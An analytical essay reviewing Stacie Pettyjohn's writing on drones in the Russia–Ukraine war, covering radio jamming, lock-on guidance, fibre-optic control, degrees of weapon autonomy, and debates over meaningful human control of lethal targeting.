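# Stacie Pettyjohn on jamming, drone autonomy and human control of weapons

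## Pettyjohn's work on drones and the terms of the debate

Stacie Pettyjohn is a political scientist who directs the Defense Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Since early 2024, much of her published work has dealt with drones, especially the small, cheap ones that Russia and Ukraine have used against each other since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Most of those drones depend on a radio connection to a human pilot. Breaking that connection usually defeats the drone, so engineers have handed some of the pilot's work to software. Pettyjohn's writing is part of a debate over how much of that work a military should hand over, and whether it should include choosing whom to attack.

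Pettyjohn came to drones from the study of air forces and war planning. She took a doctorate in foreign affairs at the University of Virginia and spent more than ten years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, before CNAS (2021) announced her appointment in March of that year. According to her staff biography, CNAS's *Stacie Pettyjohn*, she directed a programme on strategy and doctrine in the part of RAND that serves the US Air Force, and she co-directed RAND's Center for Gaming. The centre's subject is wargames, exercises in which players take the parts of opposing commanders and work through a conflict move by move. She also teaches a graduate course on wargames at Johns Hopkins University. The biography lists her expertise as defence strategy, posture, force planning (working out which forces a country needs, and how many), the defence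 budget, airpower and wargaming. It does not list ethics or the law of war, and her writing on drones is likewise mostly about what a weapon can do, what it costs and how to stop it.

Her main works on drones, in order:

- February 2024: Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution*, a report on how both armies used drones in Ukraine up to September 2023, with the thesis that drones had changed the fighting without revolutionising war.
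- March 2024: Pettyjohn's *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, an essay for the online journal War on the Rocks that condenses the report and adds a discussion of autonomous weapons.
- June 2024: *Swarms over the Strait*, with Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell, the companion report on drones in a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan.
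- September 2025: Pettyjohn and Campbell's *Countering the Swarm*, a report on American defences against drones, for which the two went through a decade of Pentagon spending, studied recent fighting in the Middle East and ran a wargame about Taiwan.
- February 2026: a commentary by Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), who took events in El Paso, Texas, as a sign that the United States had little time left to prepare for drone attacks.
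- March and May 2026: two broadcast interviews, CNAS's *How Low-Cost Drones Are Used in Modern Military Strikes* (2026), on the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, and CNAS's *Numbers Matter* (2026), on what small weapons in large numbers can do.

### The evidence behind the 2024 report

For *Evolution Not Revolution*, Pettyjohn drew mostly on secondary sources: think tank studies, press articles, and the videos and photographs that both sides post on social media. She also interviewed US and NATO officials and experts on the two militaries, but did no field research in Ukraine. The interviews were confidential, so readers cannot check who told her what.

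Pettyjohn acknowledges that the videos of drone strikes are part of a propaganda war, that nearly all of them show successful strikes, and that outsiders don't know how many attempts failed for each success. She therefore uses them to show that a certain kind of drone has hit a certain kind of target, but not to measure how often it does. The closest the report comes to a success rate is that small kamikaze drones hit about half the time, a figure from Ukrainian drone operators who were arguing for the weapon.

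Pettyjohn has firmer evidence for her claim that Russia copied Ukraine quickly. An American company, Edgesource, gave her the records of four sensors in Ukraine that detect drones made by the Chinese firm DJI. Between June and December 2022 the sensors detected 2,624 different Ukrainian drones and 284 Russian ones; between October 2022 and March 2023 they detected 3,901 and 3,817. Four sensors cover a small part of a very long front, and the two periods overlap, as Pettyjohn concedes, but a ninefold lead that almost disappeared within months is hard to explain by the chance placement of the sensors alone.

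They do not, however, show who or what was steering. The whole body of evidence on that question is weak because, as Pettyjohn explains in the March 2024 essay, a drone that crashes into a tank looks the same from outside whether a person or a program picked the tank. Only the operator knows. Manufacturers also have reason to exaggerate, and she cites the Russian Lancet-3 as a drone whose advertised autonomy did not materialise. Her finding that fully autonomous drones were rare in early 2024 is thus an expert's judgement rather than a count, based on the shortage of credible cases and the technical difficulty of the task.

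Her later work shows some direct contact with people fighting the war. In an *Expert Q&A* with The Cipher Brief nearly three years into the war, Pettyjohn says members of one unit in Ukraine told her they ordered drones for a mission no more than a week ahead, because a drone configured for last month's threats would probably need modifying again. She does not say where or how the conversation took place, and a single anecdote is no substitute for fieldwork, but it suggests that findings about this war, including her own, go out of date quickly.

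### How a pilot flies an FPV drone, and how an enemy jams it

A first-person view (FPV) drone is a small, fast racing drone. In Ukraine, soldiers and volunteers strap explosives to it. The pilot steers using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Because the drone destroys itself by crashing into its target, it is a type of kamikaze drone, which specialists also call a loitering munition or one-way attack drone.

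In the 2024 report, Pettyjohn puts the cost of an FPV drone at $400 to $700, its range at about six miles and its explosive load at three to five pounds. That is a small charge against a tank, so the pilot has to aim for a weak point. Ukrainian pilots have flown FPV drones through the open doors of armoured vehicles. Few people can do this without long practice. Ukraine's course lasted a month, and only 60 to 70 percent of students passed.

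A second person usually handles navigation and communications for the pilot, while an unarmed drone with a longer-lasting battery circles higher up and finds the targets. Pettyjohn calls several separately piloted drones working in the same airspace a "drone stack". The pilots coordinate by text chat or telephone. Drones in a swarm would instead coordinate their behaviour among themselves, and in early 2024 she saw no true swarms in Ukraine, despite headlines claiming otherwise.

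An FPV pilot flies the drone entirely through the control link, a two-way radio connection that carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot's goggles. Jamming means transmitting radio noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The noise can block either the commands or the video, depending on whether it reaches the drone's receiver or the pilot's.

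A jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, because in open air the power of a radio signal falls roughly with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is five kilometres from its pilot and half a kilometre from an enemy jammer, the pilot's signal has ten times as far to go, so with similar antennas the jammer needs only about a hundredth of the pilot's transmitting power to match it at the drone. The jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches a defended target. Pettyjohn and Campbell explain that a drone that loses its link either flies back to its starting point or falls out of the sky. During the battle for Bakhmut in spring 2023, Ukrainian soldiers reported that their quadcopters, the four-rotor camera drones used for scouting, could fly only 500 metres before pilots lost control of them.

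Jamming can also hurt the side that does it. A jammer's signal lets the enemy find and shell it, and also brings down friendly drones. Russian troops have had to switch off their jammers to attack. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that the cheap radios in FPV drones also interfere with one another, which limits how many can fly in one area. Better radios can hop between frequencies faster than a simple jammer can follow, but they cost more. Both armies also fly some kamikaze drones on long fibre-optic cables, which carry commands and video without radio. The cables keep the drones' range short and can snag on trees.

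Jamming satellite navigation attacks a different signal. GPS and its Russian counterpart, GLONASS, broadcast signals from orbit that a receiver uses to calculate its position. These signals carry no commands or video. Noise on their frequencies prevents a drone from determining its position, so it drifts off course. Spoofing, a more sophisticated attack, sends the receiver a counterfeit signal that makes the drone fly to the wrong place. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, Russian GPS jamming kept most American-made drones from working effectively in Ukraine.

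Navigation jamming barely affects an FPV drone, because its pilot steers by eye. The Shahed-136, the long-range Iranian kamikaze drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities and power stations, has nearly the opposite profile. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates that the crew enters before launch, with no pilot in contact, so jamming the control link has little effect. The Shahed does use GLONASS, but navigation jamming also has less effect on it because it carries a backup, inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements.

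### From remote control to full autonomy

The Shahed flies hundreds of miles with nobody at the controls, but people choose its target coordinates, and Pettyjohn likens these drones to cruise missiles. In her usage, the degree of autonomy that matters depends on who picks the target and who decides to attack it, not on how long the drone flies by itself.

Remotely piloted weapons are at one end of the scale, and the ordinary FPV drone is the clearest example. A person finds the target, decides to attack and steers the drone until impact. Many drones take off, land and avoid collisions automatically. Pettyjohn counts these functions as limited autonomy, but none of them affects the decision to strike.

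A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target that a human has selected, though it may guide itself to that target, a capability called terminal guidance. In the March 2024 essay, Pettyjohn gives the example of the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that a soldier aims at a particular vehicle and that then homes in on it unaided. She puts the Switchblade 300, a small American kamikaze drone, in the same class. At the time, Ukrainian developers were trying to write cheap terminal guidance software for FPV drones. The pilot would fly the drone within sight of a vehicle and lock it on to the target. The software would then track the vehicle and steer the drone the rest of the way, even if the control link failed.

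Pettyjohn takes her definition of full autonomy, the far end of the scale, from Paul Scharre, a CNAS colleague who has written two books on military AI and reviewed a draft of her 2024 report. A fully autonomous weapon completes the whole engagement cycle on its own: "searching for, deciding to engage, and engaging targets". A drone that searches a field and recognises a tank but then waits for a person's approval does not qualify, and neither does the Javelin, which never searches. Pettyjohn uses Scharre's definition without adopting his views on which weapons the law should allow. Her example of a weapon that may qualify is the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that, according to the journalist David Hambling, can recognise 64 kinds of target and has carried out a fully autonomous attack. She relays his report cautiously and treats the drone as an exception.

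The last two classes are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Suppose a drone locked onto a vehicle loses it behind smoke, then picks up a similar one a few metres away and hits it. A human selected the first vehicle but not the second. Whether this is an error by a semi-autonomous weapon or a brief episode of full autonomy depends on how widely the software may search after losing the lock, which an outside observer would have trouble finding out.

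Drones have become more autonomous since Pettyjohn wrote. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports significant progress in partial autonomy, especially for aircraft. It also reports that fully autonomous warfare remains an aspiration and that humans still oversee the decision to engage. In August 2026, Steckler (2026) described cheap semi-autonomous drones as reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Semi-autonomous drones, the middle category, are now clearly in use, whereas in early 2024 semi-autonomy was still largely a hope for FPV drones.

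A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or is in a position to prevent it. Pettyjohn uses the first two phrases without defining them when she predicts that armies will introduce autonomy gradually and keep a human "in or on the loop" while soldiers learn to trust it. She outlines an arrangement with a human in the loop, in which an unarmed drone uses AI to pick out possible targets, a person verifies them, and an armed drone attacks.

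These terms do not correspond exactly to the scale of autonomy, because human control depends on the control link. The pilot of a semi-autonomous FPV drone is in the loop when choosing the target. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot can neither see a child walk into the drone's view nor call off the attack. The difficulty is greater for a human on the loop, whose entire role is to intervene, which requires a working connection. If the connection fails, a drone built to attack unless someone objects must either break off or continue with nobody able to object, and its designers have to decide which before it takes off.

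## Why jamming pushes drones toward autonomy

Because an FPV drone is hard to shoot down, its main weak point is the control link. In the March 2024 essay, Pettyjohn builds a case for limited autonomy on that weakness, while explaining why FPV drones had not replaced artillery. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Electronic warfare is the most effective defence against drones.
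2. An FPV drone needs its control link until the moment of impact.
3. It also needs a skilled pilot, and skilled pilots are scarce.
4. Each drone needs its own pilot and its own radio signal, and the signals interfere with one another, so only a few drones can attack together.
5. Software that takes over once the pilot has chosen a target would need neither the link nor the pilot's dexterity for the rest of the flight.
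6. Therefore such software would blunt the jammer, widen the pool of pilots and allow larger attacks.

The first premise rests on estimates. Pettyjohn's 2024 report cites a senior Ukrainian official who blamed Russian electronic attacks for half of Ukraine's drone losses. It also cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that put total losses at about 10,000 drones a month. Most of the lost drones were commercial or home-built drones of various kinds, so the figures don't show how many FPV drones jamming stopped.

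According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable guns and vehicles with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone attacking one of these targets therefore loses contact with its pilot in the last moments of the flight, when the pilot is looking for a weak point in the armour. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, and a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 20 metres in two seconds.

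The argument supports some of the three benefits in the conclusion better than others. If the drone locks on before it reaches the jammer's radius, the jammer has little left to disrupt. The software only partly reduces the skill required, since a person still has to fly the drone to the area and find a target. It also reduces the interference in the fourth premise without eliminating it, because each drone in a larger attack still occupies a radio channel until it locks on. Pettyjohn bases her hope for larger attacks on easing the shortage of trained pilots, and all her claims are conditional. She says the software would be a notable breakthrough if Ukrainian developers could make it work cheaply.

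### How lock-on works in practice

Manufacturers described the VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. It divides the work between pilot and software. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, which makes a captured drone less useful to the enemy, and then flies by video. The screen displays the signal's strength and its ratio to the noise. When jamming begins to overwhelm the link, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Near the target area, the pilot confirms a target by eye and locks on, but can still nudge the drone toward thinner armour if the link holds.

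A drone that locks onto its target can defeat a portable jammer only if it locks on from outside the jammer's radius of 200 to 300 metres. CSIS reports that target recognition first worked at about 300 metres, which was barely far enough, and that the average in combat has since risen to about a kilometre. At that distance, the drone locks on before the jammer can interfere.

### What the software is worth

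The following example shows how much an army could afford to pay for lock-on. The $400 drone price is Pettyjohn's figure from 2024, and all the other numbers are invented.

If an army launches ten drones at $400 each and jamming stops six, each of the four arrivals costs $1,000. If lock-on software lets four of the six jammed drones arrive, the army gets eight arrivals and could spend $800 per drone for the same $1,000 per arrival. The software can therefore cost up to $400 per drone without raising the cost per arrival.

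In general, if a drone costs *c*, and a share *p* of drones arrives without the software and a share *q* arrives with it, the software's break-even price per drone is *c*(*q*/*p* − 1). This price depends heavily on the two shares. If lock-on saves only one of the six drones, five arrive, and the software is worth no more than $100 a drone.

The army could also get eight arrivals by flying twenty ordinary drones. That costs $8,000, the same as ten drones with $400 of software each, but takes twice as many flights and twice as much of the pilots' time. An army with plenty of money and few good pilots should therefore buy the software even at a price well above break-even.

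### Other answers to jamming

During the period covered by Pettyjohn's 2024 report, Russia and Ukraine mostly responded to jamming by flying more drones. Hardening a commercial drone against electronic attack raised its price considerably and did not guarantee its survival, so both armies bought more cheap ones and accepted the losses. Pettyjohn calls this "resiliency through reconstitution". It works only if some drones get through the jamming. If one in ten does, each drone that arrives costs $4,000 in the example above.

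Russia's jamming had gaps because it did not have enough jammers to cover the whole front as well as important sites in Russia and Crimea. Ukrainian troops often held their quadcopters back while a jammer was running and flew when it stopped. They also attacked the jammers themselves. In one operation that Pettyjohn describes, a special forces team flew a Styrofoam kamikaze drone into a jammer's antennas by remote control. This restored GPS, and a guided rocket then destroyed the tower. Tactics like these help temporarily on one stretch of front, and troops have to repeat them whenever the enemy moves or replaces the equipment.

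Better radios would help with both jamming and interference, but their cost would reduce the price advantage that made FPV drones attractive. Reconfiguring drones within a week of a mission, as the unit in Pettyjohn's anecdote did, helps them keep up with changes in jamming and requires little spending on hardware, but it needs technicians close to the troops. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that many of the most expert Ukrainian drone units have their own workshops. The method also makes stockpiling less practical, since drones set up for last month's frequencies would need to be reconfigured before use.

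Controlling a drone through an optical fibre cable is the most complete answer to jamming at short range. The second premise no longer applies, and neither does the interference in the fourth, yet software doesn't take over any decisions or steering. However, the cable cannot make the pilot's job much easier or let one pilot fly several drones.

A satellite link lets a human pilot control a drone at much longer ranges. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes efforts by both sides to extend real-time FPV control to distances once associated with strategic weapons. But a pilot who depends on someone else's satellites can lose the connection without any jamming. Some Russian long-range drones used the commercial satellite network Starlink for real-time control until Ukraine succeeded in restricting their access in February 2026.

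### Cable or software

According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Russian and Ukrainian armies had both run into trouble with lock-on software by mid-2025 and had turned to drones guided by fibre-optic cable instead. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russian developers were meanwhile working on fibre-optic drones, probably to avoid waiting for the software to mature. Guiding weapons by wire is decades old, but from mid-2024 these drones gave Ukrainian forces serious difficulty.

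Ukrainians cited in the study also reported poor results. In summer 2024 the head of one drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms, and added that Russian jammers stood along the front line as well as beside targets, so pilots had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch. In May 2025 a manufacturer who had tested such drones for nearly two years called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and to follow moving ones, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

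The complaint about the front line is central to Pettyjohn's argument. With lock-on, a drone no longer needs a link once the pilot has chosen a target. But lock-on doesn't help a drone that loses its link five kilometres earlier, unless the drone also has something like the VGI-9's cruise control. Even then, the pilot must regain the picture before choosing a target.

CSIS's earlier paper gives far more favourable figures than the Institute's study. It puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones now takes one or two, and a soldier can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. CSIS summarises the gain in success rate as three to four times, although its ranges imply three and a half to eight times.

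These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the manufacturers have software to sell. A strike also counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", even if it doesn't hit a particular part of the tank, although where it hits matters a good deal for a weapon with such a small charge.

The ordinary success rate is uncertain too. The Ukrainian operators in Pettyjohn's 2024 report claimed to hit about half the time. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. Pettyjohn's figure may describe good pilots, or a time before jamming intensified. If the formula above counts hits instead of arrivals, and the software raises the hit rate to 75 percent, lock-on is worth up to $1,600 on a $400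 drone whose pilot hits 15 percent of the time, but only up to $200 if the pilot already hits half the time. On these figures, the software helps mediocre pilots most, as Pettyjohn expected.

CSIS and the Institute for the Study of War may both be right. If the officers and manufacturers meant only drones that reached the target area, the success rate could be high even if many drones never got that far. Either way, the software was rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year, and the Institute found that neither side was using such drones at scale by early June 2025.

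Both answers to jamming, autonomy and fibre-optic cable, have spread since then. In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, Paul Scharre writes that many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last several hundred metres to a target by themselves when jamming breaks the link, though he gives no number. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic drones had grown from about a fifth to 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. The share may differ in Ukraine's other forces, but the Guard's increase suggests that software has not made cable unnecessary.

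Software seems to have gained most at ranges the cable cannot reach. The Hornet, an American-designed kamikaze drone in Ukrainian service, attacks Russian supply convoys with partial help from AI. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives it a range of more than 100 kilometres and a price of $6,000, while UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an unnamed source's estimate of under €5,000. At $6,000, the Hornet costs no more than the Switchblade 300 did in Pettyjohn's report, and about a sixth as much as a Lancet-3, which flies about 40 kilometres. But that is still fifteen times the price of the FPV drone in her report, so the Hornet is hardly evidence that terminal guidance has become cheap enough for the smallest drones.

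Navigation jamming also pushes even longer-range drones toward autonomy. Scharre describes Ukrainian drones that fly up to 600 miles without GPS by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. Russia has comparable systems. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that Russia began developing the technology in 2023. Some of the Russian designs can also select targets, which is a separate capability from navigation.

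Jamming has pushed drones toward autonomy, as Pettyjohn argued, but less uniformly than her argument suggests. Her premises establish that radio-controlled FPV drones need a way to cope with jamming, but not that it has to be software. Within the first few kilometres of the front, a fibre-optic control cable has often been enough.

### Evolution or revolution

The jamming argument also bears on Pettyjohn's broader thesis that drones had changed the fighting in Ukraine through evolution rather than revolution. She uses the definition of a revolution in military affairs given by Andrew Krepinevich, a strategist who worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. By his definition, such a revolution fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict by dramatically raising the combat power of armed forces, often tenfold or more. It makes old weapons and ways of fighting obsolete.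 Besides adopting new technology, armies have to find new ways of operating, connect the technology to their other systems and reorganise around it.

Pettyjohn judged that drones failed that test in 2024. Their most important job was still to find targets for artillery and correct its fire. A standard American 155-millimetre shell contains almost 24 pounds of explosive and an FPV drone carries about three, so it takes eight drones, each with a pilot, to deliver as much explosive as one shell. A howitzer can also fire its shells in quick succession.

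The networks linking drones to guns were impressive but local. Gunners using Kropyva, a Ukrainian map application, could fire as little as 30 seconds after receiving coordinates from a drone. But soldiers typed in the data by hand and often passed on decisions over WhatsApp or Google Meet, and neighbouring units frequently did not share what their drones had seen. Pettyjohn concluded that Ukraine represented "at best, the early stages of a revolution", and that drones might "truly revolutionize warfare" as they became more autonomous and connected with more of the other weapons.

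As long as every drone needs its own pilot, an army can increase its drone attacks only as fast as it adds pilots. Autonomy, the first of her two conditions, would remove that limit. A wide network, the second, would let an army use any weapon in range against a target that any drone had found. Lock-on software is a small first step toward autonomy, since it makes pilots easier to train but doesn't let one person fly many drones.

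*The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine* is an American response to Pettyjohn's report. Its author had field experience that her report lacked, having spent two years training and advising Ukraine's armed forces. It notes that her report had circulated widely in the US Air Force, and it states "unequivocally" that unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and on the water are a revolution. Two years with the troops is good evidence of how much their way of fighting had changed, but weaker evidence that the change meets Krepinevich's standard, which Pettyjohn never said was the only way to measure importance.

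Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth are harder to rebut because they accept Krepinevich's definition of a military revolution. They divide it into technological change, the evolution of military systems, operational innovation and organisational adaptation, and find that drone warfare in Ukraine meets all four criteria. Events have since supported their finding on organisation, at least. When Pettyjohn wrote in March 2024, President Zelensky had only just announced a separate drone service, and she thought it could signal a coming revolution or make it harder to combine drones with other weapons. Ukraine has since set up its Unmanned Systems Forces under their own commander.

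Pettyjohn's account of artillery is also out of date. According to Scharre, drones have now replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties. In August 2025 Eric Schmidt (2025), the former head of Google, and a co-author attributed 80 percent of casualties and 90 percent of destroyed tanks and armoured vehicles to drones. Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, and his own company developed the Hornet, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the conclusion that drones have overtaken artillery does not depend on him.

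Most of the drones were still remotely piloted, which is awkward for Pettyjohn's thesis. If a revolution has come, it came largely without the autonomy she expected to cause it. Networking is a better explanation. Kasapoğlu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington, argued in 2026 that Ukraine had combined drones, combat data and human command into a process that runs at machine speed.

The thesis still has defenders. An article in War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, argues that small drones have not made conventional forces obsolete or affected strategic outcomes, and that they belong to a longer revolution in information. Pettyjohn herself told The Cipher Brief, nearly three years into the war, that small drones had "profoundly transformed close combat", but she called FPV drones more a complement to other weapons than a replacement.

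The casualty figures are not enough to settle the dispute. Drones' share of casualties could rise because drones increased what an army can do tenfold, or because an army short of shells used them in place of artillery. Schmidt and his co-author write that Ukraine turned to drones largely to make up for shortages of conventional weapons and soldiers. To that extent, drones have replaced artillery, which Pettyjohn said they could not do. But they have not necessarily multiplied Ukraine's combat power, as her definition of a revolution requires.

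## Which decisions Pettyjohn leaves to humans, and who disagrees

Pettyjohn is comfortable with lock-on software, which steers a drone to a target the pilot has chosen. In the March 2024 essay, she describes this kind of fire-and-forget autonomy as "tightly bound in time and space" and writes that it "should not be feared". She thought cheap software of this kind would put precision weapons in more hands but would not amount to a killer robot.

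Her reassurance depends on a human selecting the target and on the weapon then acting alone only briefly and over a small area. Most homing missiles meet both conditions, so she had no need to say which matters more, but a drone can meet one without meeting the other.

### The comparison with missiles

Pettyjohn compares the software with three American weapons, the Javelin, the AIM-120 and the Switchblade 300. A soldier with a Javelin sees the target vehicle through a sight and locks the missile's heat-sensing seeker onto it before firing. Nobody can call the missile back, but it arrives within seconds. A pilot firing an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, often aims at a radar contact too far away to see. Near the end of its flight, the missile switches on its own radar to find the aircraft, and it may well attack a different one if one is in that part of the sky. The operator of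 a Switchblade watches video from the weapon in flight, picks a target on the screen and can still break off the attack if the link holds.

A human decides in all three cases, but based on quite different information. The AIM-120 already does a little searching on its own.

An FPV drone with lock-on software most resembles the Javelin missile. But a Javelin that loses its target hits the ground moments later, whereas a quadcopter can turn round and look again until its battery runs out. What the drone can do alone is largely limited by a software setting, so its developers could let it attack a similar vehicle instead without changing the hardware.

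The time between lock-on and impact has also grown. The software first worked from 300 metres, a distance that a drone flying at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour covers in about 11 seconds. The more recent average is a kilometre, which takes 36 seconds, long enough for a civilian to walk 50 metres. That is still brief, but locking on from farther away to defeat the jammer also loosens Pettyjohn's bound.

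### Why Pettyjohn doubted that full autonomy worked

Pettyjohn points out that autonomous software can recognise targets more easily in the air or at sea, where there is little else to confuse it, than on the ground, where an enemy is trying to hide. The armies in Ukraine have little standard equipment, so the software would have to learn many variants of the same vehicle. Both sides also use Soviet-designed tanks, so correctly identifying the model wouldn't show whose tank it is. Even if developers solved these problems, soldiers would still have to trust the result.

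She also noted that hardly anyone seemed to be using fully autonomous drones, even though they would offer important tactical advantages. She concluded that they were either very expensive or did not work as promised, and thought the second more likely. The Lancet-3 had already fallen short of its maker's claims. In April 2024 she told The Cipher Brief that reports such as the one of a fully autonomous attack by Ukraine's Saker Scout drone were "hard things to verify".

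A later case supports her doubts about recognition. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who used to advise Ukraine's government, told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the soldiers who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave the decision to a machine. Bondar gives no date or unit, and we can't tell from one case how often the software errs. But she adds that every branch of the Ukrainian military she had spoken to found false positives too common to take humans out of the process.

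Pettyjohn expected armies to overcome this gradually, but said fully autonomous drones could become more common "in the next year or two" (by early 2026).

The evidence from mid-2026 is mixed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote, states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a single drone and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Yet the paper also calls the V2U fully autonomous, and later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These statements are consistent only if end-to-end autonomy is the higher standard. In the paper, it means that a drone receives a goal and works out the route, target and manner of attack. Scharre's definition is less demanding, and the V2U may meet it. By either standard, Pettyjohn's forecast was about right. Full autonomy moved from doubtful claims to experiments in combat, but it did not become normal.

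### From stacks to swarms

Each drone in the stacks Pettyjohn describes has its own pilot. In the April 2024 interview, she said Israel had already reached an intermediate stage, in which one person controls several drones at once, and called it "a pretty big leap" from the drone use seen in other recent wars.

Pettyjohn's fullest description of a true swarm is in a Cipher Brief feature from autumn 2025. The drones would be "coordinating their behavior, without any human involved". In her example, a swarm on its way to a target discovers air defences, sends some of its drones to make them fire, and slips the rest through the gap. The people who launched the swarm had ordered an attack on something else, so it has picked a target that nobody gave it, which makes it fully autonomous by Scharre's definition. Pettyjohn describes what swarms might do but does not say whether an army should allow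 it.

Drones can coordinate without going that far. The feature cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. A person sets the target, and the drones work out which of them attacks first and when. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, doubted that anyone had yet built a swarm that could adapt to changing conditions.

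In the November 2024 podcast *Drones, AI, and the Changing Nature of Warfare*, Pettyjohn and Kosloff discussed how uncrewed systems and AI will shape future wars, but the published summary doesn't include Pettyjohn's views on swarms or target selection.

### The moral and legal objections

Some opponents of full autonomy hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, strongly opposes AI weapons that work without human involvement. El País also reports that some experts consider such weapons safer. Better accuracy would answer an objection about the number of wrongful deaths, but not the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill.

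Pettyjohn's essay contains a reply for terminal guidance, that a person made the decision before the software took over, but not for full autonomy. Her doubts about full autonomy are practical, and better software would remove them. In the April 2024 interview, the other guest, Zachary Kallenborn, raised the question of whether machines should take human life. In the published excerpt, the moderator then asks Pettyjohn about something else, so her silence on the question is not evidence of her opinion.

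The legal objection concerns who answers for a mistake. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, argues that the law of war requires human judgement to tell fighters from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions to reduce that harm. If a pilot locks a drone onto a vehicle, investigators at least know whose judgement to examine, but if software chooses the target, they might look to the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state.

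Mako accepts that commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use, so the law does not leave a complete gap. It is harder to establish what a commander understood about how the drone would behave. Pettyjohn's essay does not deal with responsibility, and her distinction helps with it only where a human actually chose the target.

### A few seconds to decide

A human can approve every attack and still decide very little. Critics therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which has no agreed test but at least excludes nominal approval. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a paper on Ukraine's front line, gives the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide what to attack. The paper asks when exhausted analysts start to approve whatever the software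 shows them without checking it, and adds that observers have already seen this in Gaza.

Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst could hardly check them all, but twenty working at once could spend nearly 17 minutes on each. The paper doesn't say how many people review them or how many of the 12,000 are attacked, so the total alone doesn't show that the review isn't real.

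*Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 report by ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, has firmer evidence from accidents with the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft, a British Tornado, the US Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later an officer ordered launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare. The officer either did not know or forgot under pressure that the system was in a mode in which readying the launchers started an attack automatically. The system shot down a second friendly aircraft.

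In the Tornado case the operator had less than ten seconds. ARI cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little from more than seven. One of the studies was about drivers of automated cars, though, and assessing a road is easier than telling a soldier from a farmer. Time pressure also worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

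These are weak objections to an FPV pilot who watches a truck for a minute before locking on. ARI even quotes Scharre approvingly that homing missiles are already fire-and-forget and that people need only stay in charge of authorising targets. The pilot may still lack a working understanding of the system, which is one of ARI's conditions for real oversight, if nobody has explained what the software does when it loses the target.

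ARI's evidence is a bigger problem for the next step Pettyjohn expected, in which AI proposes targets and a person verifies them. She hopes soldiers will come to trust the system as they use it. ARI sees that trust as part of the danger, because operators who trust a system stop checking it. The Cipher Brief's paper suggests treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. But the rate would be just as high if the software were nearly always right. An army could tell the difference by slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many its operators rejected.

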